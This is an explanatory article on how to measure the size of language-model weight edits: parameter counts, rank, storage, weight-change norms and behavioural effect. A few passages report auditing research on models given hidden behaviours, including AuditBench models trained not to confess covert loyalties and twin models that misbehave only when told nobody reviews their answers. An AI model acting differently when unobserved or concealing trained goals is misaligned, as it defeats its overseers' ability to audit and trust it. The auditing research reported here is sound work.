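# Comparing the size of model edits: parameter counts, weight-change norms and behavioural effect

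## What a weight edit is and why its size matters

A weight edit is a deliberate change to a language model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Even a small model has about a billion of them. People edit weights to teach a model a task, remove an unwanted behaviour, or cut out parts that seem to do nothing. Safety researchers also edit them to plant a hidden behaviour and test whether an auditor can find it. Some edits consist of a few values that someone calculated and wrote into the model file, while others are produced by further training.

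The size of an edit depends on how it is measured. Apple reports that removing a single weight from Meta's Llama-7B leaves the model unable to produce meaningful text. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained an add-on with millions of parameters, and it changed the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks by 0.6 of a point. The add-on is a far larger edit by parameter count but a far smaller one by its effect on those scores. A third measure, the distance the weights moved, can agree with either the parameter count or the behavioural effect.

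### Inside a transformer layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, for example, has 28 layers, vectors of length 1,536 and 1.54 billion parameters (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, *Scalpel and Brush*, 2026).

Each layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each block computes a correction and adds it to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into the probability that each token comes next.

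Attention is the block that moves information from one token to another. It has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output: queries and keys settle how much one token draws on another, values carry what it draws, and the output matrix converts the result back into a correction to the stream. The MLP handles each token separately. In Qwen and most other recent open models it has three matrices, named gate, up and down:

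$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,a(x), \qquad a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector after a rescaling step, SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In this model, $a(x)$ has 8,960 entries, each of which is the activation of one neuron. Neuron $i$ consists of row $i$ of the gate matrix, row $i$ of the up matrix and column $i$ of the down matrix. The two rows determine the neuron's activation on a given input, and the neuron adds the column, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream. Each neuron has 3 × 1,536 = 4,608 weights, and the whole model has 250,880 neurons.

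A weight matrix $W$ is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. The number in row $j$, column $i$ sets how strongly entry $i$ of the input counts towards entry $j$ of the output. The Llama-7B weight mentioned above is at row 3968, column 7003 of the down matrix in layer 2 (the third layer, since the count starts at zero), so it sets how strongly neuron 7003 of that layer contributes to coordinate 3968 of the stream. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named such weights super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*.

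The weight change $\Delta W$ is the edited matrix minus the original one. Since matrix multiplication distributes over addition,

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = W x + \Delta W x,$$

an edited matrix gives its old output plus a correction, $\Delta W x$, which depends on the input. This notation covers deletion as well as adjustment. To remove one weight, an editor sets $\Delta W = -W$ at that address and zero everywhere else; to remove a neuron, the editor does the same along its two rows and its column.

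Koltcov and colleagues add the change in 32-bit arithmetic and then round the sum to bf16, a 16-bit format in which many models are distributed. This format keeps between two and three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 0.2% of the weight's value is lost in rounding. An edit can therefore alter fewer entries in the saved file than in the 32-bit calculation.

### Training a change instead of writing it in

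Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. For each example, the optimiser adjusts the model's weights slightly to make each token of the answer more probable given the tokens before it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the relevant studies use a variant called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the scores of the rest of the group.

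Either kind of training can act on all the weights or on a chosen few, and the choice is the edit's scope. It can also act on the weights indirectly, through a low-rank adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the standard form. They freeze the original matrix $W_0$, which has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and write the change to it as a product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

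The matrix $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The optimiser adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$, usually much smaller than $d$ and $k$, limits how many independent directions the correction $\Delta W x$ can take. With $r = 1$, every column of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the same vector, so the corrections for all inputs lie along one line. With $r = 8$, they can span eight independent directions in Qwen's 1,536-dimensional residual stream. The constant $\alpha$, chosen before training, sets the overall scale. With the common settings $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$, the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ is 2.

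Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so a new adapter changes nothing at all. Once training is over, one can compute $W_0 + \Delta W$ and store the sum. The model then runs exactly as fast as it did before, and its file looks like that of any other model of the same design. (The original experiments put adapters on the attention matrices only. Later work often adapts the MLP too.)

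### Five weights, ten neurons, one adapter

Three edits of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct will serve as running examples.

In the smallest edit, somebody overwrites five entries in the down matrix of one layer, without any training. The editor has to choose both the places and the values, from a theory of what those entries do or by trial and error. An AI can also make edits "by hand". Koltcov and colleagues used an AI agent, and in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rewrite weights in two smaller Qwen models without any gradients (the slopes that determine which way an optimiser moves each weight).

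The next edit retrains only ten neurons, which together have 46,080 weights, about 0.003% of the model. *A Few Bad Neurons (2026)* describes such an edit to Google's Gemma, intended to make the model less sycophantic, that is, less ready to agree with whatever the user believes. Training runs as usual, except that a mask multiplies the gradient by one for the chosen neurons and by zero for all the others. Many optimisers also apply weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step whatever its gradient, so the mask keeps the other neurons unchanged only if weight decay is turned off for them too.

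The last edit is a rank-8 adapter on the four attention matrices of every layer, with about 2.2 million trained parameters, or 0.14% of the model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) used an adapter of the same design on OLMo-1B, an open model with 16 layers, where it had 2.1 million parameters, or 0.16%. The 2.2 million parameters are entries of $A$ and $B$ rather than of the model's own matrices, but the products of $A$ and $B$ can change all of the roughly 154 million attention weights in Qwen.

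### Three senses of size

People most often describe an edit's size by its number of parameters, which can mean either trained parameters or changed entries. Trained parameters are the numbers that an optimiser or editor is free to choose, and changed entries are the weights that differ after the edit. The two counts are the same, or nearly so given rounding, for the five weights and the ten neurons, but they differ by a factor of about 70 for the adapter.

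The second sense of size is distance, or how far the edit moved the weights from their original values. The usual way to compute it is to square the change in every weight, add up the squares and take the square root. In an invented example, the editor changes each of the five weights by 1, retraining changes each weight in the ten neurons by 0.001, and the adapter changes each attention weight by 0.0001. The distances are then about 2.2 for the five weights, 0.2 for the ten neurons and 1.2 for the adapter, so the edit with the fewest parameters has the largest distance.

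The distance can also change while the count stays the same. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write an edited layer as $(W + m\,\Delta W)\,h$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $m$ sets the strength of the edit. Lowering $m$ from 1 to 0.5 halves the distance but leaves the number of changed weights the same. The effect on the model's answers is harder to predict, because the change in the layer's output passes through all the later layers, which do not respond in proportion.

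Behavioural effect, the third sense of size, is how differently the original and edited models behave when given the same prompts. It includes the target effect, which is the change the editor wanted, and side effects, which are all the other changes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters (2026)* describes an edit to one small component of a language model, intended to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The surprised faces are the target effect. Side effects were measured by how much the output probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. This was done on the 20 tokens either side of each place where the component mattered, and on text where it played no part.

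The measured size of a behavioural effect depends heavily on the measure chosen, more than a parameter count or a weight distance does. Koltcov and colleagues have their model pick the most probable token at every step, and they note that a weight change that alters even one of those choices changes all the text after it. Comparing answers word for word will therefore make a slight edit look drastic. Benchmark averages, by contrast, can hide large changes. A shift of 0.6 of a point, like the one in Qwen2.5-7B, could occur if almost no answers had changed, or if hundreds had gone from wrong to right and nearly as many from right to wrong.

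### Who needs to know

Researchers who call their edit minimal usually mean that it changes few parameters. Hu, Tang and colleagues describe theirs as "highly localized", and their leading example changes 1,023 values in Qwen3.5-0.8B. For some purposes, a parameter count is the right measure. The LoRA paper was largely about reducing the storage needed for many versions of a model. In one of its GPT-3 set-ups, each version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a saving that follows directly from the number of trained parameters. But a low count does not establish that an edit barely disturbs the model, because that claim is about how far the weights move or how much the model's behaviour changes.

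Auditors have the opposite worry, that an edit which looks small may not be. *Introspection Adapters (2026)* draws on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models for practising audits. Its makers gave each model one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as covert political loyalties, and then trained it not to confess. Behavioural tests can miss such edits altogether. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers, and its twin did not. The researchers then tried ten standard attacks on every pair, and both twins showed the bad behaviour at rates the researchers could not tell apart. The attacks therefore revealed almost no difference between the twins, although they behaved very differently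 when told that nobody would review their answers. An auditor who has the original weights could also measure how far each model's weights had moved from them, which does not depend on the choice of prompts. That distance alone would not show which twin was harmful, though, because the harmless twins had been fine-tuned too.

Customers who reach a model only through a company's servers cannot see its weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, argue that a method for detecting unannounced changes should let the auditor set a threshold for the size of change it detects. To test methods against this standard, they built 58 altered versions of each of five models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters), ranging from barely changed to ruined. They had to measure the alterations in different units: training steps for fine-tuning, the fraction of weights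 removed for pruning, and the spread of the random noise for added noise. These units cannot be converted into one another, which illustrates the wider problem of comparing edits. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with all three methods they tried.

Other people want an edit to make a particular change and as little else as possible, so they have to measure more than the target effect. When an adapter teaches a model new facts, for example, a score on those facts would miss the side effects reported in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter (2025)*. The original model declined to answer 15% of the test questions, and after training it almost never declined. Some of the adapted models also began giving the same few answers to many questions, and in certain configurations the number of distinct answers fell by half.

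## Counting the parameters in an edit

A parameter count can mean at least four numbers. Two are the counts of trained parameters and changed entries mentioned above. The others are the number of bits needed to store the edit and the edit's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output.

Some papers confuse the number of trained parameters with the number of changed weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduce an adapter called TinyLoRA and write that it can train models with "as few as 1 changed parameter". The adapter can have just one trained parameter, but that parameter scales a matrix in every adapted layer, so training it changes billions of entries in the model's weight matrices.

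### Formulas for trained parameters

Setting $m$ individual weights takes $m$ numbers. Retraining $n$ neurons of a gated MLP takes $3dn$ numbers, where $d$ is the length of the residual-stream vector, because each neuron has two rows and one column of weights, all of length $d$.

A LoRA adapter on a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns trains $r(d+k)$ numbers, $rd$ of them in $B$ and $rk$ in $A$. The rank $r$ must be at least 1, so this count has a minimum, which increases with the width of the model. Morris and colleagues put the minimum for Llama3-8B at 3 million.

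Two later designs get under the floor by freezing the thin matrices. LoRA-XS starts from the singular value decomposition of the original matrix, which breaks the matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by how strongly the matrix stretches them. The adapter keeps the top $r$ pairs, with output directions in $U$, input directions in $V$ and strengths in $\Sigma$, and trains only a small square matrix $R$ between them:

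$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,R\,V^{\top}$$

That is $r^2$ parameters per matrix, whatever $d$ and $k$ are. TinyLoRA goes further and builds $R$ out of $u$ fixed random matrices $P_1,\dots,P_u$:

$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Only the coefficients $v_1,\dots,v_u$ are trained. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They draw separate random matrices for each weight matrix but use the same coefficients everywhere, so the whole adapter has $u$ parameters. Without sharing, even one coefficient per weight matrix would require 560 parameters for Llama-3 70B, which has 80 layers with seven matrices each.

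### A worked count

Take a model with vectors of length 4,096, 32 layers and 11,008 MLP neurons per layer. Each layer has four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three MLP matrices of 4,096 × 11,008, or 202,375,168 weights in all. The 32 layers together have about 6.48 billion, leaving out the embeddings and a few small vectors. (Many newer models have smaller key and value matrices, which lowers these totals a little.)

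Ten neurons have 3 × 4,096 × 10 = 122,880 parameters. A rank-8 adapter trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters for each attention matrix and 8 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 120,832 for each MLP matrix, which comes to 624,640 per layer and 19,988,480 for the model. The product $BA$ has almost no zeros, so the adapter changes nearly all of the 6.48 billion entries in these matrices, about 324 for every parameter it trains.

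| Edit | Trained parameters | Changed entries, before rounding | Stored size | Highest rank in one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weights set by hand | 5 | 5 | 31 bytes | 5 |
| TinyLoRA, 13 shared numbers, $r=2$ | 13 | 6.48 billion | 26 bytes | 2 |
| LoRA-XS, $r=8$ | 14,336 | 6.48 billion | 29 kB | 8 |
| Ten neurons in one layer | 122,880 | 122,880 | 246 kB | 10 |
| LoRA, $r=8$ | 19,988,480 | 6.48 billion | 40 MB | 8 |
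| Full fine-tuning of these matrices | 6.48 billion | 6.48 billion | 13 GB | 4,096 |

The order of the edits by size depends on the measure. TinyLoRA has more trained parameters than the hand edit but takes less storage, and the ten-neuron edit has a higher rank than an adapter with 163 times as many parameters.

### Rank and degrees of freedom

An edit's rank is different from the number of entries it changes, though the two are easy to confuse because "low-rank" and "sparse" both sound like "small". A matrix with ones down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank but very few non-zero entries, and a matrix filled with ones has rank one even though every entry is non-zero.

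Changing one entry of a weight matrix is a change of rank one, and changing five entries in different rows and columns is a change of rank five. Retraining ten neurons alters ten rows of the gate and up matrices and ten columns of the down matrix, so the change to each matrix has rank ten at most. Unlike LoRA, which changes many entries at low rank, full fine-tuning can change few entries at nearly full rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared four models before and after training with RL or preference methods. By its count, fewer than a third of the entries had changed, yet the average rank of the changes was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

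Degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which an edit can vary. An edit usually has slightly fewer of them than it has trained parameters. In LoRA, multiplying $B$ by any invertible $r \times r$ matrix and $A$ by its inverse doesn't change their product, so a rank-$r$ change has $r(d+k-r)$ degrees of freedom rather than $r(d+k)$. Across the 224 matrices of the example, this removes 14,336 out of 20 million. A neuron has $3d-1$ degrees of freedom for a similar reason, since doubling its up row and halving its down column doesn't change its output.

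These corrections hardly matter in practice. For TinyLoRA, however, the rank of the change doesn't indicate the number of degrees of freedom. TinyLoRA makes a rank-2 change in each of 224 matrices, but it has only 13 degrees of freedom because the same 13 coefficients determine all 224 changes.

### Storing the edit

The description length of an edit is the number of bits needed to describe it to a recipient who already has the original model. Describing a hand-set weight requires both its position and its value. Specifying one of 6.48 billion positions takes 33 bits, since $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion, and a bf16 value takes 16. Five such weights therefore take 245 bits, or 31 bytes. The 13 numbers in a TinyLoRA adapter take 26 bytes in bf16, with no bits needed for positions because the recipient already knows where the numbers go.

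Positions take much less space to store when the changed weights are grouped by neuron. The example model has 352,256 neurons, so 19 bits identify one, and its 12,288 values can follow in a fixed order without individual positions. For an edit to ten neurons, the positions take 24 bytes out of 246 kB. If the same number of changed weights were scattered through the model, each would need a 33-bit position, and the positions would take about twice as much space as the values.

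Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, faced this problem when sending weight updates from the machines that train a model to the machines that run it. Their basic format uses 4 bytes for each changed entry's position and 2 for its value, so sending only the changed entries saves space if fewer than a third have changed. Storing the gaps between positions and compressing the values reduces the total to about 3.2 bytes per changed entry.

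The 26-byte total excludes other numbers needed to reconstruct the edit. TinyLoRA's frozen directions $U$ and $V$ hold about 5 million numbers in the example model. The receiver can recompute these instead of being sent them, but only from exactly the same original weights. The random matrices add another 11,648 numbers, which software can regenerate from a seed. A 64-bit seed would take 8 bytes, nearly a third of the adapter's size. The seed can also carry some of the edit, because choosing the best of 1,000 seeds adds about 10 bits of information.

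The total also leaves out the search for the parameter values. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at every adapter size, averaged each over three seeds and kept the best. Kulkarni and colleagues searched for the same kind of parameter values with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of earlier guesses to choose the next one. On average across their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, this method passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 generated answers. GRPO used 101,000, about fifty times as many, although the two methods' edits have the same description length. Kulkarni and colleagues scored the answers the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, which their method can train on directly and GRPO cannot.

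The same goes for hand edits. Specifying the address of a super weight takes 33 bits, but that figure leaves out the work of finding the weight. A receiver who already had a list of 16 candidates would need only 4 bits. A description length therefore means little unless its author states what the receiver already has.

An adapter's size in bytes depends on the precision of its parameters as well as their number. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Morris and colleagues found that adapters with 32-bit parameters performed better than 16-bit adapters of the same size in bytes, despite having half as many parameters.

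### When an entry counts as changed

For trained edits, the number of changed entries depends on the number format. Hu, Zhao and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after each update in a GRPO run. In 32-bit format, 99.5% of entries changed per update. After rounding to 16 bits, 2.4% changed in fp16 and 0.61% in bf16, which has coarser steps. After rounding to fp8, an 8-bit format, 0.07% changed.

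In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using GRPO. At each step, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bf16 value.

The cause is the rounding to bf16 described earlier, in which the stored value of a weight $w$ changes only if the weight moves by roughly $|w|/256$. Adam, the optimiser in these runs, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate per step, here 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small steps add up, and many of these accumulated changes eventually become large enough to alter the bf16 values.

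For this reason, a figure for one step cannot be used as the figure for a whole run. The result also depends on the unit counted. In the Qwen3-30B-A3B runs, more than 94% of the weight tensors (matrices and vectors) had at least one changed entry at each update. Counting tensors would therefore make each update look like a change to almost the entire model, even though less than 1% of the bf16 entries changed.

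### Does RL change only a small subnetwork?

The best-known claim about changed entries comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who reported that RL alters only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. They compared public models from before and after training and counted the weights that differed. The sample covered seven training methods, including GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers). SFT changed 85% to 94% of parameters. They suggested that changing fewer parameters may be why RL preserves a model's earlier abilities better.

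The type of training mattered less than the data. SFT on the model's own correct answers changed about 9% of the parameters in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while DPO on text unlike the model's own output changed about 93% of the parameters in two other models. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that updates are sparse when the training text is already probable under the model.

Their count treats two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. This tolerance makes no difference for a weight near 0.02, where neighbouring bf16 values are 0.00012 apart. Near 0.001 they are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

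An appendix gives the results for smaller tolerances. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, the share of parameters counted as changed rises from 4% to 28% for Eurus-7b-kto and from 19% to 48% for a Mistral model trained on maths with RL, but stays at about 32% for DeepSeek's 7B maths model. The appendix also includes mistral-orpo-alpha, which falls outside the headline range even at the original tolerance, with 47% changed.

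In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the fixed tolerance unreliable and count every entry whose bf16 value differs. On a newer set of public models, they found that RL had changed between 8% and 64% of entries and SFT between 81% and 99%. RL still changed fewer entries than SFT under this stricter count, but in some of these models it changed too many to call a "small subnetwork". When they raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. *The Path Not Taken* and Miahi and Belilovsky both cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity vanished or nearly vanished with 32-bit weights.

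The evidence is better for the second part of the claim, that different training runs change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, and about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and training methods. In a middle layer, the weights that changed in both runs of a pair made up 55% to 60% of those that changed in either, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

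Zhu and colleagues attribute the overlap to the structure of the pretrained model, which steers training towards certain regions. But rounding must also account for some of it, because small weights cross the bf16 threshold most easily and runs that start from the same model have the same small weights. When Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of the network in a way that preserved its outputs, the overlap disappeared. This result doesn't separate the two explanations, because a rotation also changes which weights are small.

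Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, rejects the subnetwork claim. Verma counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its matrix, and found no changed weights in either a LoRA run or a full fine-tune. But this threshold is much coarser than the one Mukherjee and colleagues used for the subnetwork claim. If the standard deviation were 0.02, a weight would have to move by more than 0.0002, which is twenty times their tolerance. The result shows that the changes were tiny, but not how many weights changed.

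Verma also compared the total distance the weights moved, relative to their original size, and found it about seven times smaller with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The whole difference can't be credited to LoRA, because the LoRA run used a 32-billion-parameter model stored in a 4-bit format and stopped at step 100, while the full fine-tune used a 14-billion-parameter model and ran to step 200. The results table also gives the overall change in per cent, which makes it a hundredth of the values for the attention and MLP weights, even though those weights make up most of the model. The per cent signs are probably a mistake, but the ratio of seven holds either way.

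Read as plain fractions, Verma's figures fit the earlier counts surprisingly well. Suppose that training nudges every weight at random, and that weights and nudges both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. If the nudges are $\delta$ times the size of the weights, the share of bf16 entries that end up different is about

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(370\,\delta),$$

where 370 is an average over bf16's uneven spacing. The MLP weights in the full fine-tune moved by $\delta = 0.00106$, which gives 24%, well inside the range of 5% to 30%. Ten times that distance gives 84%, about what SFT produces. The LoRA run's $\delta$ of 0.000146 gives 3%, so an adapter that changes 6.48 billion entries on paper might change only about 200 million once someone merges it into a bf16 model.

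These figures are rough because real weights and updates are neither independent nor perfectly bell-shaped. But they show that a count of 5% to 30% can arise just from how far the weights moved, even if training doesn't single out any subnetwork.

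## Norms of the weight change

A norm reduces the matrix $\Delta W$ to one number. The distance described earlier, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is the Frobenius norm. A Frobenius norm of 1 can come from one large change or from millions of tiny ones, so it helps to compute other norms too. Some use the entries $\delta_{ij}$ of $\Delta W$, and others use its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions.

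| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum \delta_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\sum \sigma_i^2}$ | Straight-line distance between the old and new weights |
| Spectral norm | $\sigma_1$ | Largest correction to any input of length one |
| L1 norm | $\sum \lvert\delta_{ij}\rvert$ | Total movement, added up weight by weight |
| Largest entry | $\max \lvert\delta_{ij}\rvert$ | Biggest change to any single weight |
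| Nuclear norm | $\sum \sigma_i$ | Total stretch, added up direction by direction |
| Stable rank | $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | Roughly how many directions carry the change |
| Relative norm | $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F / \lVert W\rVert_F$ | Distance as a share of the original weights |

For a given Frobenius norm, the L1 norm is smallest when all the change is in one entry and largest when it is spread evenly over all entries. The nuclear norm behaves the same way, with directions in place of entries. Rank counts every direction the matrix stretches, however weakly, while stable rank gives weak directions almost no weight. A change can therefore have nearly full rank, as the ones Mukherjee and colleagues measured did, and still have a stable rank close to 1.

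A relative norm depends on which norm goes into the ratio. Suppose $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its Frobenius norm is about 82 and its spectral norm about 2.6. A rank-one change of norm 1 is then 1.2% of $W$ by the Frobenius norm but 39% by the spectral norm. (Trained matrices usually have larger spectral norms than random ones, so the second figure would be lower in practice.)

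The choice of denominator matters just as much. In the model used for the worked count, which has 6.48 billion weights, changing ten neurons by 1% of their own norm amounts to a change of only about 0.004% of the norm of all the weights.

### Three changes with the same Frobenius norm

The following three changes to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix each have a Frobenius norm of 1. The first adds 1 to a single entry. The second adds or subtracts 1/4,096 at every entry, in a pattern that makes every column a multiple of the same vector, so the change has rank one. The third adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1/4,096 to every entry.

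| Change | Spectral norm | L1 norm | Largest entry | Nuclear norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense, rank one | 1 | 4,096 | 0.0002 | 1 | 1 |
| Random noise | 0.03 | about 3,270 | about 0.0013 | about 54 | about 1,024 |

The spectral norm of an $n \times n$ matrix of random noise is close to $2\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation of its entries. Here the norm is about 128/4,096, or 1/32.

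To find the average effect, draw an input $x$ of length one at random, with no direction more likely than any other. The average of $xx^\top$ is then the identity matrix divided by the number of columns $k$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,\Delta W^\top\big) = \frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{k}.$$

The result depends only on the Frobenius norm, which is the same for all three changes, so the typical correction (the root of this average) has length 1/64, or about 0.016, for each. In the worst case, the single entry and the rank-one change each produce a correction of length 1, but the noise produces one of only about 0.03, a 32-fold difference.

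The inputs to a real layer tend to lie along certain directions. If these line up with the one direction that a rank-one change acts on, the change's effect will be close to its worst case, and if they are nearly orthogonal to it, the effect will be close to zero. The effect of noise depends much less on the direction of the inputs, because its worst case is only twice its average.

The choice of norm can affect research findings too. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the weight changes of a small image classifier in several ways and found that the spectral norm tracked forgetting better than the L1 norm did.

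### The norm of a low-rank adapter

For a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, $\Delta W$ has 16.8 million entries, but there is no need to compute them all to find the Frobenius norm. With $s = \alpha/r$,

$$\lVert sBA\rVert_F^2 = s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^\top B^\top B A) = s^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(B^\top B)(AA^\top)\big].$$

The last step moves $A^\top$ from the front of the product to the back, which does not change the trace. Both $B^\top B$ and $AA^\top$ are 8 × 8, and computing them takes about half a million multiplications, compared with 134 million for the full product $BA$. The eigenvalues of $(B^\top B)(AA^\top)$, multiplied by $s^2$, are the squared singular values of $\Delta W$, so this matrix also gives the spectral norm, the nuclear norm and the stable rank. There is no similar shortcut for the L1 norm or the largest entry.

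The norms of $B$ and $A$, the matrices in the adapter file, can be badly misleading substitutes for the norm of $\Delta W$. Before training starts, $A$ already has a substantial norm although $\Delta W$ is zero. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes both norms but leaves the edit unchanged. In a rank-2 adapter, the two terms of the product can also cancel. If both columns of $B$ equal $u$ and the rows of $A$ are $v$ and $-v$, the product is $uv^\top - uv^\top = 0$. The product of the two norms gives only an upper limit on the norm of $BA$.

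Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, avoid the problem by working with $\Delta W$ throughout. They use a version of the trace formula that computes the inner product of two adapters, which measures how far the two changes point the same way. A norm doesn't measure direction, since $\Delta W$ and $-\Delta W$ have the same norm, and the paper's results show how much direction can matter. For four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained some adapters to comply with harmful requests and others to refuse them or do harmless tasks, then tried to identify the harmful adapters from the weights alone.

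Each method's score is how often it ranked a harmful edit above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The Frobenius norm scored between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the test. A method that compared each update's direction with those of known harmful and harmless updates scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Unlike the norm, this method needed a set of reference adapters for the same base model.

Another tempting shortcut is to compare the norm of the edited matrix with the norm of the original. The two are related by

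$$\lVert W + sBA\rVert_F^2 = \lVert W\rVert_F^2 + 2s\langle W, BA\rangle + s^2\lVert BA\rVert_F^2,$$

where the middle term is positive if the change points along $W$ and negative if it points against it. When that term is zero, an edit with a relative norm of 1% increases the norm of the matrix by just 0.005%.

In *Scaling DoRA*, Zelenin and Zhuravlyova (2026) apply this expansion to each row of a matrix. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that needs the row norms of $W + sBA$ at every training step, and all six software frameworks they surveyed formed the full product $BA$ to get them. Computing the three terms separately cut the memory for one matrix of width 8,192 from 768 to 241 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Numerical precision matters here because, in a Qwen2-VL-7B adapter they measured, bf16 would have rounded all 1.77 million of DoRA's row-scaling factors to exactly 1.

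Rounding is also a problem for an auditor who has only a merged bf16 file and must subtract the original weights from it. Suppose, as before, that weights and changes follow independent bell curves. At the relative norm of Verma's LoRA run, 0.000146, the difference between the two files would have only about a third of the true change's Frobenius norm, because most entries would round back to their old values.

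### Combining matrices

Most edits change more than one matrix, and there are several ways to combine the norms of these changes. Suppose one edit makes a change of norm 1 to a single matrix, and another makes a change of norm 0.1 to each of a model's 224 matrices.

| Method | One matrix changed | 224 matrices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the summed squares | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the norms | 1 | 22.4 |
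| Mean over the changed matrices | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean over all 224 matrices | 0.004 | 0.1 |

The second edit is a tenth the size of the first by one method and 22 times as large by another. Of the four methods, only the root of the summed squares gives the straight-line distance between the two models. Averaging over layers is harmless when every edit covers the same layers, but when edits differ in scope, the comparison mostly reflects the choice of denominator.

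Verma's figures show a milder version of this in real runs. The full fine-tune moved the model's input and output embeddings much less than its attention and MLP weights, and the LoRA run did not move the embeddings at all. Verma pooled all the weights to get a seven-fold gap between the runs. A plain average over the five groups of weights in the results table would give a gap of more than nine-fold.

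### Why a norm is not a property of the function

Multiplying a neuron's up row by any factor and dividing its down column by the same factor doesn't change the neuron's output. For example, if someone multiplies the up row by 10 and divides the down column by 10, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

Suppose an editor had planned to change the neuron's down column by a vector of length 1 and its up row by another vector of length 1. In the rescaled model, the change to the down column needs a length of only 0.1 to have the same effect on behaviour, while the change to the up row needs a length of 10. The norms of the two edits were equal before the rescaling and now differ by a factor of 100, although each edit has the same effect as before.

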